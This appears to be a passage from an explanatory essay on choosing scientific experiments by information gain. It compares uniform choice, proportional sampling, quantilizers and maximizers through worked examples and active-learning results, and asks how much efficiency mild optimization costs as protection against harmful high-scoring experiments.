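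Choosing an experiment uniformly at random gives an expected information gain of Ī. Sampling in proportion to information gain raises this to Ī(1 + CV²), and maximizing raises it to Ī times the multiplier. The sampler therefore achieves a fraction (1 + CV²)/multiplier of the maximizer's expected gain. In the three-experiment example, CV² is 0.58 and the multiplier is 1.92, so this fraction is 82%.

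The more information gain varies between experiments, the better the sampler does relative to uniform choice, but it may still do far worse than the maximizer. The loss is greatest when there is one excellent experiment among a huge number of poor ones.

### One good experiment in a million

Suppose one experiment in a list of a million would yield 10 bits of information, and each of the others would yield 0.001 bits. The others total about 1,000 bits, so the sampler picks the good experiment in only about 1% of draws.

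| Rule | Chance of picking the best experiment | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 0.0001% | 0.001 |
| Proportional sampler (β = 1) | 1% | 0.1 |
| β = 1.5 | 50% | 5 |
| β = 2 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 10 |

The sampler's expected information gain is about a hundred times that of a uniform choice, but only a hundredth of the maximizer's. It would need about 100 draws on average to find the good experiment, which would take about two years if each experiment took a week.

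Raising β to 2 removes nearly all of this loss, but also most of the protection. If the 10-bit estimate belonged to a manipulative experiment, the chance of running it (the middle column) would rise from 1% to 99%.

Improving the ordinary experiments can lower the sampler's expected gain. If each yielded 0.01 bits instead of 0.001, their combined weight would rise to 10,000 bits. The sampler would then pick the best experiment only about once in 1,000 draws, and its expected gain would fall from 0.1 bits to 0.02.

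### When sampling costs little

The loss shrinks quickly as the number of good experiments grows. If the same list of a million contains 100 experiments that would each yield 10 bits, the sampler picks one of them half the time, and its expected gain is 5 bits. With 1,000 such experiments, the expected gain is 9.1 bits. So the sampler loses less than a tenth of the maximizer's gain even when only one experiment in a thousand is good, provided that the rest yield almost no information.

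Sampling can even do better than picking the highest-scoring experiments when a laboratory runs several at once. Suppose a list of 40 experiments includes 10 copies of one test, which settles a yes-or-no question and is worth 1 bit. The other 30 address unrelated questions and are worth 0.8 bits each. A laboratory that picks the 10 highest-scoring experiments runs the same test 10 times and learns 1 bit. Drawing 10 different entries from the list in proportion to their gains yields about 6.7 bits on average.

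A maximizer that recalculated the gains after choosing each experiment would skip the second copy, which adds nothing, and pick nine of the other tests, for a total of 8.2 bits. Choosing uniformly at random would yield about 7 bits here, slightly more than the proportional sampler, because the list contains no poor experiments to avoid. The proportional sampler's advantage over the top 10 is therefore weak evidence that proportional weights are good.

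Sampling also loses less efficiency when the scores are unreliable. In the list with one good experiment in a million, suppose the estimator wrongly gives 10 of the poor experiments a score of 20 bits. The maximizer picks one of those 10 and gains 0.001 bits, while the sampler's expected gain is still about 0.08 bits. But if the laboratory removes each experiment that yields far less than its score, the maximizer reaches the good one on its eleventh attempt, while the sampler needs more than 100 attempts on average. So in this example, sampling has the advantage only if the laboratory can't recognize and remove the bad estimates.

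### Sequences of near-best choices

A laboratory usually cares about what it learns from a whole series of experiments. It can build a batch *greedily*, by repeatedly adding the experiment that contributes the most information beyond what the batch already provides. *PowerEvaluationBALD* notes that such a batch provides at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible batch of the same size.

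The standard proof extends to a rule that makes near-best choices. Let G* be the information from the best batch of K experiments, and G the information from the batch chosen so far.

1. Adding the whole of the best batch would contribute at least G* − G.
2. If experiments contribute less when added to a larger batch, their K separate contributions add up to at least this amount. At least one of them therefore contributes (G* − G)/K or more.
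3. Suppose the rule's next pick is expected to contribute at least a fraction α of the largest available contribution. On average, it closes at least α/K of the gap between G and G*.
4. After K picks, the average remaining gap is at most (1 − α/K)^K of G*, which is less than e^(−α).

The batch therefore provides on average at least 1 − e^(−α) of the best batch's information. The maximizer has α = 1, which gives 63%. A sampler with α = 0.5 is guaranteed 39% and would need twice as many experiments to reach the 63% guarantee. On the list with one good experiment in a million, α starts at 0.01, so the guarantee is about 1%.

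The fraction α has to hold at every step, and it can fall as results come in. In the dose example, the sampler's expected gain is 77% of the maximum on the first draw, but it falls towards 60% once the slope is nearly known. The guarantee for a long series is then 45%.

The second step requires the results to be independent of one another once the true theory is known. A shared source of error can violate this. Suppose a laboratory's scale has an unknown bias that isn't part of the theories under test. Weighing a standard kilogram has zero information gain about those theories, but it makes every later measurement on that scale more informative. Neither the maximizer nor the proportional sampler would choose that weighing, and both could choose batches far less informative than the best one.

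The argument also applies to a laboratory that recalculates the gains after each result, but only in comparison with the best list fixed in advance. A plan that adapts to the results might do much better than any fixed list. The proof doesn't cover such plans because a surprising result can make an experiment more valuable, as when a negative result from B returns a confident scientist to 50–50.

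### Tests on labelling data

The closest evidence comes from active learning, the choice of which examples to label. Kirsch and colleagues point out that a label can be the result of a scientific experiment that takes months. They compared *top-K* selection, which takes the K examples with the highest information gain at once, with sampling examples with probability proportional to a power of their information gain. Their sampler never picks the same example twice within a batch.

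The first test used four slightly altered copies of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 10 labels per batch. Sampling with β = 1 needed clearly fewer labels than top-K to reach a given accuracy. It performed nearly as well as BatchBALD, which scores a batch as a whole so that duplicates don't count twice. With β tuned to 8, sampling did better than BatchBALD. BatchBALD used batches of 5 because larger ones took too much computation.

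The other tests used more varied data:

| Data | Labels per batch | Exponent | Result of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-camera images | 100 | 1 | Slightly better than top-K, much better than uniform choice |
| Effects of an infant health programme | 10 | Several | Clearly better than top-K and uniform choice at the better settings |
| Characters, with one colour rare | 100 | 1 | Slightly more accurate than top-K, with a smaller accuracy gap between colours |
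| Characters, some partly hidden | 100 | 1 | About the same as top-K |

The health data came partly from a real programme and partly from simulation. On these data, the sampler behaved like uniform sampling at β = 0.1 and improved as β rose. In a fully simulated version of the task, results were best around β = 5, and higher values made the sampler behave more like top-K. So a moderate exponent can be more efficient than either extreme, but the best value isn't necessarily 1.

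Sampling and top-K also took only about 0.2 seconds each to choose 100 examples from 10,000. BADGE, which looks for a varied batch, took 82 seconds, and BatchBALD took about 90 minutes. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that sampling is never worse than top-K and that there is no reason to keep using top-K.

This conclusion comes from comparing sampling with top-K, a weak baseline because it doesn't recalculate information gain after each label, as a true maximizer would. Much of sampling's advantage could therefore come from avoiding duplicates.

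Another of their tests measured how much worse a classifier does when out-of-date scores are used to choose its training examples. They trained a classifier on 20 labelled digits, then kept choosing new ones by the information gains calculated at that point. It did as well as a classifier whose scores were recalculated after every label, but fell behind after about 40 labels. When they froze the scores at 120 labels, the next 50 choices did no worse than recalculated ones. Top-K is therefore most wasteful early in a project, when each result changes the scores the most.

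In an earlier test, *PowerEvaluationBALD* reported that sampling with an exponent of 8 did better than BatchBALD on two copies of the digits. An exponent that high makes the result poor evidence about how much efficiency is lost through mild optimization.

### Choosing one label at a time

A fairer comparison would recalculate the scores after every label. *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (Kalkanli, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) includes one, although it mainly tests a new training method. It compares proportional sampling with β = 1 to top-K on several datasets, including images, news articles and measurements of flowers. Some runs added one label per round, which makes top-K the same as the maximizer.

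The table shows their reported accuracies after 100 labels with conventional training, averaged over seven datasets. *Entropy* here means the model's total uncertainty about a label. Unlike information gain, it includes uncertainty that no amount of learning would remove.

| Score | Labels per round | Proportional sampling | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 | 54% | 53% |
| Information gain | 10 | 50% | 49% |
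| Entropy | 1 | 55% | 46% |
| Entropy | 10 | 50% | 37% |

With information gain and one label per round, the maximizer had no overall advantage. It was about three percentage points better on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, but about three points worse on house numbers and colour photographs. These differences are about as large as the variation between the eight runs on each dataset.

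When the score was entropy, sampling did better than taking the top score on all seven datasets, even with one label per round, so avoiding duplicates within a batch can't explain the gain. A likely reason is that the highest entropies often belong to blurred or ambiguous examples, whose labels improve the model little. Sampling helped most with the worse score, as expected from the earlier calculations for unreliable estimates.

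However, the tie under information gain doesn't show that sampling is as efficient as maximizing. Kalkanli and colleagues didn't include uniform random selection in these comparisons, so the two rules may have tied because neither was much better than that. This is a real possibility with only 100 labels.

*Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning* (Zhao, Jiang and Chen, 2024) tested seven established methods, including one based on information gain, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The experiments started with 10 labels and added 10 per round. With fewer than 100 labels, none of the methods reliably did better than random choice, and with up to 500, almost all still did not. If an estimator contains so little useful information, weakening the search for high scores loses almost no efficiency, but estimating the scores also brings little benefit.

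Testing theories also differs from classifying images. A classifier can learn something from most photographs, and its accuracy depends on learning from many kinds, whereas a scientific question may depend on one unusual experiment, as in the list of a million. None of these tests measured how much efficiency sampling would lose in that case.

### Evidence from molecules and language models

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues also ran their molecule test over several rounds of active learning, starting with only 2,000 scored molecules. In each round, the GFlowNet proposed 200 more, a program estimated how tightly they bind to a target protein, and the researchers trained the network that predicts the scores on the results.

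The GFlowNet consistently found better molecules than random selection or MARS, which samples with a Markov chain. Its best molecules were also more varied, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.64 for MARS. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that maximizes reward, failed to train on this task, so the molecule test has no result for a maximizer.

PPO did produce results on a simpler task, a four-dimensional grid with high rewards near its 16 corners. The GFlowNet found better points in fewer rounds, and those points were farther apart. The predictor started with only 512 known points, so a method that concentrated on one promising corner could easily miss better ones.

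In both tasks, the reward was a predicted property of the object, not information gain. The results therefore don't show how many more experiments a proportional sampler would need to identify the right theory, and neither do the earlier GFlowNet-AL results.

FlowRL, which applies GFlowNet ideas to training language models, is a more distant analogy because it rewards good answers and a model can easily attempt the same problem many times. Its results in the grid test by Sinha and colleagues also suggest that high performance could come from concentrating on a few good answers instead of sampling answers in proportion to their rewards.

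### Whether the loss is too large

Google DeepMind judged that limiting optimization would probably reduce performance too much, and this is reasonable for the list with one good experiment in a million. A laboratory would not accept a hundredfold loss in efficiency if a competitor could run the best experiment immediately, and the laboratory's staff would soon raise β.

The judgement is much less convincing when there are many good experiments. Proportional sampling loses about 9% of the information on the list with 1,000 good experiments, and it caused no measurable loss in the image-labelling tests. The comparison also depends on the laboratory's other expenses. Even a 9% loss could be expensive if planning, approval and analysis cost far more than the experiment, as in many clinical trials, but a larger loss may be acceptable if a robot can run thousands of tests overnight.

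A laboratory could maximize information gain when choosing which wavelength of light to measure, and sample in proportion to it when choosing how to recruit and question patients. This would limit the loss in efficiency to experiments where an error in the score could hurt someone. But the laboratory would have to sort its experiments correctly, because sampling wouldn't protect patients from a harmful design that was put in the wrong group.

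Discarding the weakest experiments before sampling also reduces the loss, but it can restore the maximizer's optimization pressure. On the list of a million experiments, removing everything worth less than 0.01 bits would leave only the one that a maximizer would choose.

### Measuring the loss in a particular laboratory

A laboratory can estimate its own loss by counting how many experiments each rule needs to reach a set level of certainty. A simulation could work as follows:

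1. Draw one theory from the current probabilities and treat it as true.
2. Let a rule choose an experiment, and simulate the result from the true theory.
3. Update the probabilities, recalculate the gains, and repeat until one theory reaches 99%.
4. Repeat the whole process thousands of times for uniform choice, the proportional sampler, a quantilizer and the maximizer.

Two examples illustrate such a test. In each, a laboratory chooses from a list of 100 experiments to decide between two theories that start out equally likely, and it can repeat any experiment with new subjects. Both lists include experiment A from the earlier table, which settles the question at once. The other 99 experiments are as weak as C on the first list and as good as B on the second. The table gives the average number of experiments needed and the chance that the laboratory runs A before it finishes.

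| Rule | Weak list: experiments | Weak list: runs A | Good list: experiments | Good list: runs A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 42 | 42% | 3.7 | 4% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 9.8 | 98% | 3.2 | 32% |
| Proportional sampler | 3.8 | Over 99.9% | 3.6 | 8% |
| Maximizer | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The proportional sampler needs almost four experiments on either list, but it usually avoids A only on the good list. On the weak list, the other experiments provide so little information that the laboratory keeps drawing until it draws A. If A were dangerous, sampling would delay the harm by about three experiments and almost never prevent it. On the good list, the laboratory usually reaches 99% certainty from other experiments before it draws A.

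The number of experiments isn't enough to judge the trade-off, so the laboratory should also record how often each rule runs its top-scoring experiments before reaching its goal. If some experiments are much more expensive or slower than others, it should count money or time as well. A few very long runs can make averages misleading, so it should set a maximum number of experiments and report how many runs fail to finish.

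The simulation should use the experiments that the trained sampler proposes, because a GFlowNet may not learn its target distribution accurately. The quantilizer's result depends on q, so the laboratory should try several values of q.

A simulation in which one of the listed theories is always true also favours the maximizer, because it excludes misspecified models. The laboratory should repeat the simulation with results generated by a plausible theory that isn't on the list, and count how often each rule leads to 99% certainty in a false theory, since reaching certainty quickly is no advantage in those runs.

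If enough past experiments exist, the laboratory can use real results instead of simulated ones. It hides the results of finished experiments, uses each rule to select which to reveal, and measures how soon the updated theories predict a separate set of results chosen at random beforehand. This requires no new experiments, but it can test the rules only on designs that scientists have already thought of and agreed to run.
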